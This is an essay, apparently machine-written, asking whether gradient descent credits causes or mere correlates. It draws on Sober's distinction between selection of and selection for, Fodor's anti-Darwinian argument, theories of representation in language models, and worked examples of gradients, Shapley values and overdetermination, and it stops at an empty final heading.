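# Does gradient descent credit causes? Gradients, natural selection and spurious correlates

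## Gradient descent, credit and the two senses of selection

Gradient descent fits a mathematical model to data through many small corrections. Engineers use it to train neural networks, such as image classifiers and language models. At each step, a computer calculates how a slight change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect the network's error, then shifts all the numbers a little in the directions that lower it. Natural selection, which people often compare to training, involves no such calculation. Organisms survive and reproduce as wholes, and their offspring inherit useful traits along with whatever else the parents carried.

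That difference suggests that gradient descent might be better than natural selection at distinguishing what helped from what merely came along with it. Its calculation treats each parameter separately, which makes it look much like a test of what caused the improvement. Whether it is such a test, and which causes it would identify, depends on what "helped" means and on what is supposed to have helped.

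### Networks, loss and a single step

A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the probability that the mushroom in the photograph is poisonous. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the units that feed into it by numbers attached to the connections, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function (one whose graph is not a straight line). These multipliers, called weights, make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. The training data specify the network's inputs and desired outputs, but not what a hidden unit should do.

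The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is on its training data. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made the standard training method widely known, used half the sum of the squared errors:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Here y is what an output unit produced, d is what it should have produced, and the sum runs over all output units and training examples. Language models use a different loss, based on the probability the model gave to the word that came next, but the procedure for lowering it is the same.

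The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss would change if each parameter moved alone. One step of gradient descent is then:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × gradient

Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by a single parameter, w, and should turn the input 2 into the output 6. With w at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is ½(2 − 6)² = 8. The rate at which the loss changes with w is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8, so raising w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the new w is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 2.88. The rate is now −4.8, so the next step is smaller. The arithmetic is the same for a network with billions of parameters. All of them change at once, although each rate describes the effect of changing one parameter while the others stay fixed.

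Backpropagation finds the whole gradient in two passes through the network. Nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network would also work, but it would be far too slow for a large network. On the forward pass, the computer runs the network on an example and stores every unit's output. On the backward pass, it starts at the output units, where (with the squared-error loss) the effect on the loss of a small change in a unit's output is the difference between the actual output and the desired one. It then works back through the layers. A hidden unit can affect the loss only through the units it feeds, so the computer adds up its effects through each of them, scaled by the connecting weights. This is the chain rule of calculus, applied from the end of the network to the beginning.

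The gradient of the loss with respect to a single weight is the loss's sensitivity to the receiving unit's total input, multiplied by the sending unit's output. If that output is zero, the weight gets no correction from the example, however large the error.

Backpropagation computes the gradients, and a separate rule turns them into parameter changes. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023), a survey of ways to train networks, treats these as separate steps because the same gradients can be used in plain gradient descent or in more elaborate rules such as Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. In 1986, Rumelhart and his co-authors were already often using momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous change to the current one. A parameter's change therefore need not be proportional to its current gradient.

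### The problem of credit

Backpropagation addresses a problem that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described in 1961, before the algorithm existed. He called it credit assignment. A program that plays chess or checkers makes an enormous number of internal decisions during a game, but at the end it learns only whether it won or lost. The problem is to work out which decisions deserve the credit. Minsky considered giving each of a million decisions a millionth of it. He thought this could work if the decisions were sufficiently independent of one another, but that machines with such independent decisions were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

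Minsky's example of how this can go wrong was R. M. Friedberg's program for writing other programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions and ran them on small tasks, such as computing the logical AND of two bits. After a success, it made the instructions in the successful program more likely to appear again in the same places. Such a rule can also favor instructions that contributed nothing to the success. Friedberg's program did learn to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this at least partly to credit assignment. A program succeeds because a group of instructions works together, and he saw little reason to expect much from rewarding them one by one.

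One way around the difficulty was to find signals of success closer to the decisions. At each move, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Minsky admired, compared its immediate estimate of a position with the estimate it got by looking several moves ahead. It learned from the difference between the two, without waiting for the game to end.

Neural networks had their own credit problem, which concerned the hidden units. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) described the problem as it stood before their method. Since about 1960, researchers had had a simple learning rule for networks without hidden units, which compares each output with its target and corrects the weights in proportion to the error. But such networks cannot represent some elementary tasks, such as switching on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Minsky and Seymour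 Papert had analysed these limits in 1969 and pointed out that a layer of hidden units removes them, provided the connections are right. Nobody had an equally powerful rule for finding the right connections, because a hidden unit has no target and therefore no obvious error to correct.

Backpropagation gives each hidden unit an error signal by passing the output errors back through the weights. David Parker and Yann Le Cun independently developed similar methods. In a 1986 demonstration, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network on 100 of the 104 facts about relationships in two families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. The network then got the remaining four right. One hidden unit came to distinguish the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. The input gave each person a separate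 unit and did not explicitly encode any of these features.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update, to make the weights easier to interpret. A weight then stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it back up, so they concluded that its final size indicates how useful it is in reducing the error. This claim about credit concerns usefulness on the training examples and leaves open whether what a weight responds to would be useful elsewhere.

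Ororbia defines credit assignment as giving credit or blame to each element of a system according to its contribution to the system's final behaviour. This definition depends on what counts as a contribution. Friedberg's instructions could gain credit by being present when things went well, whereas the backward pass assigns each weight the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Philosophers of biology have a pair of terms for a very similar contrast.

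### Selection of and selection for

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, introduced the terms "selection of" and "selection for" in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) and explained them with a child's toy, a closed container with several levels and holes between them that get narrower towards the bottom. A child puts in balls of various sizes and shakes, and only the smallest balls reach the lowest level. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) recounts a version in which those balls are also the green ones. Shaking the toy selects both the green balls and the small balls, since they are the same balls. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because the balls fell through as a result of their size.

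Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines the two senses of selection in biology. There is selection for a trait in a population if having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if organisms that have it are, on average, fitter than those that lack it. Only the first definition requires the trait to cause the advantage. A trait that meets only the second is a free rider, which spreads but not because of its own effects.

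Hearts are the usual example. They pump blood and make a thumping noise, so in a population where only some organisms have hearts, the organisms that pump blood are exactly the ones that make the noise. Sober (2010) points out in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that both traits then have the same average fitness and spread together, but there was selection only for pumping. Traits can be tied together in this way because one gene has two effects on the body, or because two genes lie so close on a chromosome that they are nearly always inherited together. A neutral or even harmful trait can then spread because it is tied to a beneficial one.

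How could anyone tell the two apart if they never separate? By separating them, in thought or in the laboratory. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, spells out the test for the toy as a pair of counterfactuals, with red in place of green. A ball that was red but not small would have stayed up, and a ball that was small but not red would still have come down. For hearts, Sober proposes muffling the noise while leaving the pumping alone, then doing the reverse, and seeing which change harms the animal. With genes, experimenters can disable one of a linked pair and leave the other. (Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini have disputed whether natural selection itself can support the distinction.)

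These terms don't fit gradient descent exactly. The toy sorts balls without changing them, and natural selection works on populations whose members reproduce, whereas gradient descent usually changes a single network. Still, philosophers have applied the idea of selection to learning before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* lists several, including David Papineau, who speaks of learning, and Fred Dretske, who appeals to conditioning.

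Selection is supposed to explain function on an etiological theory, on which a thing's function is what it, or things of its type, were selected for. This is why the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound. On such a theory, a language model's misleading answers have the function of misleading only if training selected for misleading people. They don't have that function if the misleading content came along with something else that training favoured, such as a confident tone.

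### What could receive the credit

Philosophers who write about function have long argued over a frog that cannot tell a fly from a pellet by sight. In Artiga's description, the frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past at the right distance and speed, and where frogs evolved, enough of those things were flies. One could say that evolution favoured certain connections in the frog's nervous system, a sensitivity to small dark moving things, or the catching of flies.

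The same choice arises with neural networks. Suppose someone trains a network to recognise poisonous mushrooms from photographs in which nearly all the poisonous ones lie on a blue cloth and the edible ones on a wooden table. The network comes to rely partly on the blue. Credit could go to a parameter, such as the weight on a connection from a hidden unit that responds to blue. It could go to a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network can detect and use, here the blueness of the background. Or it could go to a property of the world, here the toxin in the mushroom, which the person training the network wanted it to track.

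Any parameter can be changed slightly, so the gradient has an entry for each one. It has no separate entry for "blue background". Many parameters may help detect the blue, and a single parameter may serve several features, so credit given to parameters does not translate simply into credit for features. The toxin has no entry either, and it can affect training only through the photographs and their labels (the correct answers).

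Two kinds of causal claim are easily confused. One is about contribution to the loss, meaning the difference that a parameter or a feature, as the network uses it, makes to the training loss. The blue background contributes to the loss, because the network's predictions get worse if we recolour the cloth in the training photographs and leave the network and the labels unchanged. The other is about causal relevance to the label, meaning whether changing a feature in the world would change the correct answer. Moving a mushroom from a blue cloth to a wooden table makes it no safer to eat, so the background is not causally relevant to the label.

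A feature can also bear on the correct answer without affecting the network's predictions. The toxin bears on the correct answer everywhere, but if it leaves no visible trace, its presence makes no difference to any prediction. Even a plainly visible core feature, meaning one that bears on the correct answer in every setting of interest, contributes nothing if the network does not use it. The blue cloth is what statisticians would call a spurious correlate, because it goes with the correct answer in these photographs but may not in the next set.

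In Sober's terms, the blue background is like the smallness of the balls if the outcome is the training loss of a network that already uses it, because it affects that loss. If the outcome is the mushroom's toxicity, which the background doesn't affect, it is like their greenness. Whether gradient descent credits causes is therefore two questions. The first is whether a parameter or feature can grow during training without having helped to lower the loss, as a free rider would. The second is whether training favours features that bear on the correct answer over those that merely accompany it in the data.

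## Philosophical arguments about causes, correlates and selection

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that natural selection could not support the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for", because a process that responds only to which organisms succeed cannot separate a cause of success from something that always accompanies it. He thought the same difficulty affected learning. Gradient descent is an interesting test of his argument because it calculates something that he said natural selection could not.

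### Fodor's argument

Fodor's *Against Darwinism* (2008) begins with the frog that snaps at flies. As long as most of the small dark dots around it were flies, a frog that snapped at dots ate as well as one that snapped at flies. In Fodor's view, saying that there was selection for snapping at flies makes a claim about a situation that never arose. The claim is that if most of the dots had been BB pellets, frogs that snapped only at flies would still have flourished, and frogs that snapped at any dot would not.

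The phrase "selected for" has an unusual logic. Someone who selects elephants also selects animals that live in Africa, if that is where elephants live. But she may have selected them for their big ears and not for where they live, even if exactly the same animals have both properties. Philosophers call such a phrase intensional: swapping one description for another that fits the same things can turn a true statement into a false one. "Believes that" behaves in the same way. The argument then runs as follows:

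1. To explain why organisms have the traits they have, the theory of natural selection must say which traits there was selection for.
2. When two traits always occur together, selection for one differs from selection for the other only in what would have happened if the traits had come apart.
3. Only two things could settle what would have happened: the intentions of whoever does the selecting, or a law about which trait wins.
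4. Natural selection has no intentions.
5. There are no such laws.
6. So the theory cannot explain why organisms have the traits they have.

Fodor uses a grandmother who breeds zinnias for the market to illustrate the role of intentions, which natural selection lacks. Even if the zinnias that fetch the best prices all have elaborate roots, she selects for price, because that is her aim. Her aim also determines what she would choose if the best-selling plants had short roots.

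A law could also distinguish the trait that was selected for from its correlates, since laws cover possible cases as well as actual ones. But Fodor thought that whether a trait helps depends too much on everything around it for there to be such a law. Being green helps an animal on a green background, unless it also hides the animal from its mates. Traits also don't compete one at a time, because whole organisms live or die. Nothing in natural selection holds everything else fixed, as a scientist can in a laboratory.

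Fodor accepted that species evolved from common ancestors, but he concluded that explanations by natural selection are historical narratives. For example, Napoleon may have lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for cavalry, but no law connects mud with the outcomes of battles.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) expanded the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*, and answered their critics in the paperback edition. They accept that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes reproductive success, and that scientists can discover it by suppressing one trait and keeping the other. They deny that natural selection can do anything comparable, because it cannot look inside the organism, run an experiment, form a theory or ask the designer. They argue that it responds only to the correlation between a trait and reproductive success, which is the same for both linked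 traits.

They compare Darwin with the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, because both explained what organisms are like by how they interact with their environment. Fodor had already applied the point to learning. An animal is rewarded for what it does, whatever mental state caused it. If two different beliefs would make a rat press the same lever, rewarding the press favours both equally.

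### What the replies establish

Elliott Sober's reply starts from his causal definition of "selection for". On that definition, denying all facts about selection for means denying, for example, that resistance to DDT ever helped an insect survive. Sober takes this consequence as a sign that one of Fodor's premises is false. Causal claims may well imply something about cases that never occurred. If a woman fell because she slipped on a banana peel, she would normally have stayed upright had she not slipped. But as Sober points out, the claim still describes what actually caused what. It can be true even though nothing examined the case in which she didn't slip.

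Sober also rejects the premise that there are no laws, and offers the biologist R. A. Fisher's model of sex ratios as a counterexample. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so when males outnumber females, the average female has more offspring than the average male. If mating is random, and sons and daughters require the same resources to raise, there will then be selection for producing daughters. This generalisation covers populations that have never existed. It applies only under certain conditions, but gravity also follows laws even though its pull on the Earth depends on where the sun and moon are.

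Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that the law of gravity involves only masses and distances, whereas a law of selection would need a separate entry for every kind of creature and every kind of environment. This is a reasonable objection to a single law covering all adaptations, but it does little to weaken Sober's position, because he says biology has only a collection of models like Fisher's, each for its own kind of situation.

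Other critics objected to the demand for a mechanism that picks out the right trait. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, wrote in his review, *It Got Eaten* (2010), that if one of two linked traits is causing greater reproductive success, that trait is the one being selected for. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher argued similarly that dark colouring helped some moths survive, and that no further mechanism was needed to distinguish it from the traits that came with it. According to the blog post *At last, a proper review of Fodor and Piatelli-Palmerini* (2010), Godfrey-Smith traced the error to treating selection as an agent, a mistake that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini had criticised in others.

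In a letter to the London Review of Books, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that this definition makes the theory empty. If "selected for" just means "caused reproductive success", then selection for a trait cannot explain why the trait causes reproductive success, any more than John's being a bachelor explains why he is unmarried. But biologists want selection to explain why a trait is common now, not why it causes reproductive success. Their answer is that the trait helped earlier generations reproduce, and it does not follow by definition from this that the trait is common now.

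Fodor had also conceded that Sober's sieve, the toy that sorts balls of different sizes and colours, does not sort by colour, and that the structure of the device settles this without any intentions or general laws of selection. Sober asked why mechanisms in nature could not settle the matter in the same way. A bird that spots pale moths on dark bark seems to be such a mechanism. If so, Fodor's third premise left out an option.

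I think the critics won the argument about whether there are facts about which traits were selected for. They did not show that the outcome depends on which of two inseparable traits was the cause, but they did not need to. A biologist can accept that the thumping of hearts spread along with the pumping and still say correctly that pumping caused both to spread. Someone training a network to recognise poisonous mushrooms has a more practical worry, because she wants the network to rely on the mushroom and ignore the cloth underneath it.

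### A process that does compute a counterfactual

The gradient calculation isolates each parameter's effect on the loss, which is close to what Fodor's laboratory scientist does and natural selection cannot do. The backward pass also uses information from inside the system, including the weights and the stored output of every unit. No mind has to be involved while the calculation runs. By the standard Fodor applied to the sieve, he would have to accept that there are facts about which parameters training changes because of their effect on the loss.

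The engineer's intentions don't settle what training selects for, even if the grandmother's do with her zinnias. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini treat breeding as the easy case because one can ask the breeder. Yet they note that animals bred for better wool or more milk also acquired curly tails, floppy ears and piebald coats, which nobody was breeding for. The engineer's intentions are a similarly poor guide to what her network learns. She wants to detect poison, but the training calculation uses only the photographs, the labels and the current parameters. Given the same inputs, it would produce the same result if she had wanted to detect blue cloth. Her intentions explain why she chose that data, but they have no further influence on which features the network comes to use.

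Sober has less to explain, because on his account selection for a property requires that the property had certain effects, whether or not anything calculated them. A cruder method that tried random changes and kept the ones that helped would also select for changes that lower the loss. Calculating the gradient divides credit more finely. A useless gene can spread because it is near a useful one, but plain gradient descent leaves a parameter unchanged if a slight change in it would not affect the loss, even if its neighbours are useful.

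This answers Fodor for parameters, but his example was about flies and dots in the frog's surroundings, and gradient descent varies the parameters while holding the training data fixed. Suppose the blue cloth and the poison always go together in the mushroom photographs. Someone would have to photograph a poisonous mushroom on wood to separate the cloth from the mushroom, and no entry in the gradient describes the network's loss on that picture. If the network can detect both the cloth and the shape of the gills, training may strengthen both, in proportions that depend on how each appears in the pixels, not on which would help identify poisonous mushrooms in a forest.

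The problem also arises with only one detector. In these photographs, a hidden unit that responds to the blue cloth also responds to the presence of a poisonous mushroom. The gradient cannot determine which of the two training selected the unit for detecting, because both descriptions apply to the same unit with the same weights.

Philosophers who explain mental content by selection have tried to solve the frog version of the problem with counterfactuals. Artiga sets out their reasoning, known as the target of selection argument. They conclude that the detector is for flies, because frogs would not have evolved a detector for dots if the dots had not been flies, and would have evolved one for red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles.

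Goode and Griffiths objected that this reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. If flies had not been good for frogs, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever was. By the same logic, the frog's detector is for detecting things that increase fitness, and so is every other detector in nature. The same problem arises for a neural network. If blue had not correlated with the label "poisonous", training would have used something else that did, so each unit would be for detecting whatever lowers the loss.

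One can answer the more modest causal question of whether training selected for sensitivity to blue because that sensitivity lowered the loss. One could recolour the cloths at random, train the network again, and check whether it still came to rely on blue. If it did not, the answer is yes. This result would not show what makes mushrooms poisonous.

### Dretske and Butlin on learning

Correlation is part of Fred Dretske's theory of how learning gives internal states their meaning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) states the theory as three conditions: an internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its environment, the system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

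Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system already goes into a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks, the pellet tastes good, and a connection forms between the state and the pecking. Learning has recruited the state as a cause of pecking because the state correlated with the presence of red pellets. According to Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and it causes the pecking because of what it represents.

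Butlin argues that AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets all three conditions. During training, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training tends to preserve the weights through which the pattern produces the answer "panda". Dretske's theory was meant to identify agents. Butlin counts this case against it because AlexNet, like a heart, has functions but doesn't pursue goals, so it isn't an agent.

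Dretske's third condition seems to me about right as an account of how training gives credit, though, and it makes no exception for spurious correlates. If most of the panda pictures contain bamboo, then a pattern that responds to bamboo also goes with the answer "panda", and training will recruit it for the same reason it would recruit a pattern that responds to pandas. In backpropagation, the gradient for a weight is the sending unit's output times the receiving unit's error signal, summed over the training set. This sum is largest when the sending unit tends to be active on just those examples where the error signal has the same sign. So the gradient describes a causal relation inside the network, how the loss would change if the weight changed, but its size depends on a correlation in the data.

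Butlin contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards that follow its actions. AlexNet receives the correct answer for each picture, and its answer has no influence on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner is told only how much reward it got, and its action affects the situation it faces next. One such system, DQN, learned to play Atari games at a human level. It used estimates of Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it adjusted the estimate in the direction of this quantity:

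R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Suppose a move scores nothing but leads to a position from which the system can get a high score. The first time, the system may not yet have an accurate estimate of that position's value. Once it does, the middle term is large, and the estimate for the earlier move goes up. Over many games, credit passes back along the sequence of moves that led to the score.

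Butlin concludes that a system like this can have goals, because it learns to choose actions for their consequences. A second network, trained by supervised learning to copy the first one's moves, could play identically and still have no goals on this view, because its own training was not sensitive to consequences. Language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents either, since their outputs during that training do not affect their later inputs.

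Unlike AlexNet, a learner that tries different actions can, in principle, distinguish an action that produces a reward from one that merely tends to come before it, because it sometimes does one without the other. But this varies only what the learner does. If the door that leads to the treasure is always both red and on the left, trying other doors will not reveal whether to look for red doors or left-hand ones. Fodor's complaint about the rat and its lever still applies to internal states that would lead to the same actions in every situation the learner meets.

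### Selection without rivals

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection, in which weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to persist. They see one crucial difference from natural selection, that mutations are random whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss. Another difference also bears on whether training is selection at all. In natural selection, variants exist side by side and some leave more descendants, whereas gradient descent overwrites each configuration with a new one, so the two never compete.

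Whether this matters depends on one's theory of functions. The traditional etiological theory, which ties a thing's function to what it was selected for, requires reproduction. Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, has generalised the theory to remove this requirement. In his version, a trait's function is the activity that led to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Connections between nerve cells can then have functions even though they don't reproduce, because whether they survive depends on what they do.

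A single network with no rivals does not meet this condition, because it has not outlasted anything. If engineers trained several networks and kept the best, that would be selection in Garson's sense. It would explain why they kept this network, but not what gradient descent did inside it.

The weights within one network are a more promising population. They affect one another because once one weight has helped correct an error, less error remains to drive changes in the others. If training also shrinks the weights, as in the 1986 family-tree network, those that the gradient no longer maintains shrink toward zero. This resembles differential retention, although training usually changes the sizes of weights rather than keeping some and discarding others. I think that an ordinary network's weights satisfy Garson's condition only on a generous reading, and that the network as a whole does not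 satisfy it.

Nicholas Shea, whose theory Butlin adopts, avoids the difficulty by listing learning from feedback as a source of functions separate from natural selection. If anything that persisted because of its effects had a function, so would a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons everyone who tries to repair it. Shea therefore lists particular processes, and he picks natural selection and learning because they are how complex systems in nature come to produce outcomes reliably. A single network trained on feedback qualifies, whether or not it has competitors. However, neither theory gives a way to choose between two features that were both present whenever training went well.

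### What training on text could select for

That choice is central to a recent dispute about language models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the internal states of a model trained only on text can have meanings of their own. In a later post about the paper, they ask whether any of these states are about things like dogs, uranium, elections and rainstorms, or only about patterns in language.

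They set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must have the right causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that at least some language models satisfy both. The causal relation can run through text, because people wrote much of it in response to the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports their suggestion that some training effectively requires a model to match its outputs to how things are, which could give its states a function that involves the world. A model might also acquire such functions from examples in a prompt, without any change to its weights.

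*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the condition about selection is much harder to meet than this suggests. It concludes that a model trained only to predict text represents statistics about which words occur together, and that further training shifts what it represents towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of the model's answers. The paper argues that a system can understand things about the world without having states directed at the world, and it does not infer that such models are incompetent.

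Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*. Theories that derive meaning from selection became credible as accounts of animals, which evolved under pressure to find food and escape danger. A language model's training rewards adequate language, and on Cojocariu's view, whatever connection the model has to the world derives from that of the human raters.

What is true and what people write mostly coincide, like Fodor's flies and dots, so a state that tracks either one will help to predict text. They differ where people are often wrong. If most texts that mention a certain battle give the wrong year, the model gets a lower loss by predicting that year, so training on prediction will favour what people write over what happened. Human raters who share the mistake will push the model in the same direction. I think the objectors are right about what the training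 rewards.

An internal state of a model could still have the job of carrying information about the world. Writers mention Paris in sentences about trains, weather and distances, and a model might predict many of these sentences better if it had a state that tracks where Paris is. The information reached the model through people, but information about a fly also reaches a frog through light, and few philosophers would conclude that the frog detects only light. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model has such a state.

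Some philosophers would rather rely less on history. Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", physically identical to an ordinary person but without that person's past. If only the right history can give an internal state its meaning, then Swampman's states mean nothing, although he behaves just like the original. Butlin accepts the equivalent conclusion about agency, that Swampman would not at first be an agent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats the case as a challenge to theories that rely on evolutionary history alone, and finds Shea's looser version more useful.

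*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, goes further and bases functions on present use instead of training history. A system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, so a chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained to predict words. A component gets its function from how it contributes to what the system does. This is meant to answer Hurshman (2024), who argued that the parts of an opaque neural network cannot get functions from anyone's intentions, because the engineers do not know what the parts do. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which resists seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures. The Romans did not know about these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function because it contributed to what the builders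 wanted.

This suits researchers who want to know why a deployed system fails, and it gives a sensible result for the mushroom classifier. If people use the classifier to avoid being poisoned, a unit that responds to blue cloth contributes nothing to that purpose in a forest, regardless of how it affected the loss during training. But the unit's present uselessness does not explain how it got there. Explaining that requires looking at what the gradient was measuring during training when it strengthened the unit's connections.

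## What the gradient of a single parameter measures

Each entry in the gradient is a partial derivative, which describes how the loss would change if someone intervened to raise one parameter slightly and left everything else alone. Philosophers who hold an interventionist theory of causation think causal claims are about changes of this kind. On their view, salt causes ice to melt because adding salt, and changing nothing else, would make the ice melt. A partial derivative is therefore a causal fact about the network. But it concerns a tiny change to one parameter, and training makes larger changes to all of them together.

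### The forward pass as a causal model

A neural network's program specifies exactly how each unit's output depends on its inputs, and nothing else affects the result. Anyone with a copy can change a weight, run the same photographs through again and see how the loss changes. In contrast, someone who studies the causes of a disease seldom knows the whole mechanism, and has to worry about unmeasured factors that influence both the supposed cause and the disease.

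Backpropagation gives the result for tiny changes without the reruns. The chain rule adds up a weight's effects along every path to the loss:

effect of a weight on the loss = sum over paths of (product of the local effects along the path)

Suppose raising a weight by 0.001 raises a hidden unit's output by 0.002, which is a local effect of 2. That unit affects the loss by two routes, with effects of 3 and −1. The weight's total effect is then 2 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 4. If the second route had an effect of −3, the total would be zero and the weight would get no correction, even though it strongly affects the loss along each route.

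A long path has many local effects to multiply, and Ororbia describes how their product can shrink or grow exponentially as the error signal travels back through a deep network. For example, ten local effects of 0.5 multiply to about 0.001. The tiny gradient is correct, because nudging the early weight would make little difference, but the network may still depend heavily on what its early layers do.

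To assign credit, backpropagation needs a loss and a model of how that loss would change if the parameters changed. A chess program that has only the result of a lost game has no formula for how its opponent would have answered a different move, so it cannot differentiate through the game. The mushroom classifier has a complete model of how its loss depends on its parameters given the pixels, but that model does not cover what produced the pixels.

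### A network with three weights

Suppose a simple mushroom classifier has three inputs, each of which is 1 if the photograph shows a particular feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features are, in order, gills of a certain shape, a blue cloth, and a wooden table.

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

loss = ½ (prediction − target)²

The training photograph shows a poisonous mushroom with those gills on a blue cloth, so the input is (1, 1, 0) and the target is 1. All three weights start at 0, which makes the prediction 0 and the loss 0.5. The gradient for each weight is the prediction minus the target, times that weight's input, which gives (−1, −1, 0).

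The weight for the table gets no credit, because the picture contains no table and changing that weight would have no effect. The weights for the gills and the cloth get equal credit. With this one photograph, the calculation would be the same whichever of the two was relevant to the mushroom's toxicity.

A step size of 0.5 moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The prediction becomes 1 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0. If the loss had kept falling at its initial rate, the changes to the first two weights would each have lowered it by 0.5, for a total of 1.0, twice the actual reduction.

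| Change | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|
| w₁ moves alone | 0.375 |
| w₂ moves alone | 0.375 |
| Both move | 0.5 |
| Linear forecast for both | 1.0 |

Half of the gap between the forecast and the actual fall in loss comes from the size of the step. As w₁ rises, the error shrinks, and so does the benefit of raising w₁ further, so moving w₁ alone lowers the loss by 0.375 rather than 0.5. The same is true of w₂. The other half comes from interaction, because both weights correct the same error. Once w₂ has moved, moving w₁ lowers the loss by only 0.125.

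The weight w₁ contributed 0.375 to the fall in loss if it changed first and 0.125 if it changed second, an average of 0.25. Giving each weight 0.25 accounts for the whole fall of 0.5. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the proceeds of joint work in this way, averaging what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. The gradient at the starting point gives the rate at which changing each weight would begin to reduce the loss, not each weight's share of the total fall.

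After the step, the gradient is (0, 0, 0), but setting w₁ back to 0 would raise the loss to 0.125, and setting both weights back would raise it to 0.5. A zero gradient means that a small change to a weight would make almost no difference to the loss. The whole prediction may still depend on that weight, just as a plant that gains nothing from more water may still die without any.

### Contributions that a small change misses

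Redundancy can hide a contribution even from someone who removes the parameter altogether. Take a network whose output is the smaller of 1 and u + v:

output = min(1, u + v)

At u = v = 1 the sum is 2, so the output is 1 and a small change in either parameter has no effect, which means both derivatives are zero. Removing either parameter alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

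Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it, then the window would still have broken if either one had not been thrown. A simple counterfactual test therefore implies that neither throw caused the breakage. The gradient is likewise zero for both u and v. If training also shrank every weight slightly at each step, as Rumelhart and colleagues did with their family trees, u and v would both fall until their sum dropped just below 1 and the gradient began to counteract the shrinkage. Each would then be about a half, and removing either would halve the output.

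The reverse case is a pair of parameters that help only together. If the output is u × v, the target is 1 and both parameters are 0, then raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Both derivatives are therefore zero, although raising both parameters to 1 would remove the whole error. The philosopher John Mackie gave the example of a short circuit that burns down a house only because there is flammable material nearby. Schaub (2019), in *What are Neural Networks made of?*, points to a similar result in statistics, that a feature may not improve a prediction until other features are present. Schaub argues that random starting values help here because they create some weak but usable features by chance. If v starts at 0.1, for example, the gradient for u is not zero, so training can increase u, which in turn gives v a larger gradient.

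A third source of zero gradients is a unit that is switched off. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that nothing downstream depends on such a unit while it is off. The zero gradient correctly reflects the unit's present contribution on that example, but a large enough change in the incoming weights would switch the unit on, and it might then help. If the unit is off on every training example, gradient descent doesn't change its incoming weights until changes elsewhere in the network switch it on.

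Older kinds of unit have an S-shaped response that flattens at both ends, so a strongly active unit can also have a gradient close to zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) warns that gradient-based explanations of a network's behaviour can therefore mislead. It introduces DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and traces the difference in output back through the network. In the example with u and v, a comparison with u = v = 0 would show that the output had risen from 0 to 1. The result depends on the reference, and the follow-up paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), leaves open how best to choose one.

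### Adding up credit over a whole training run

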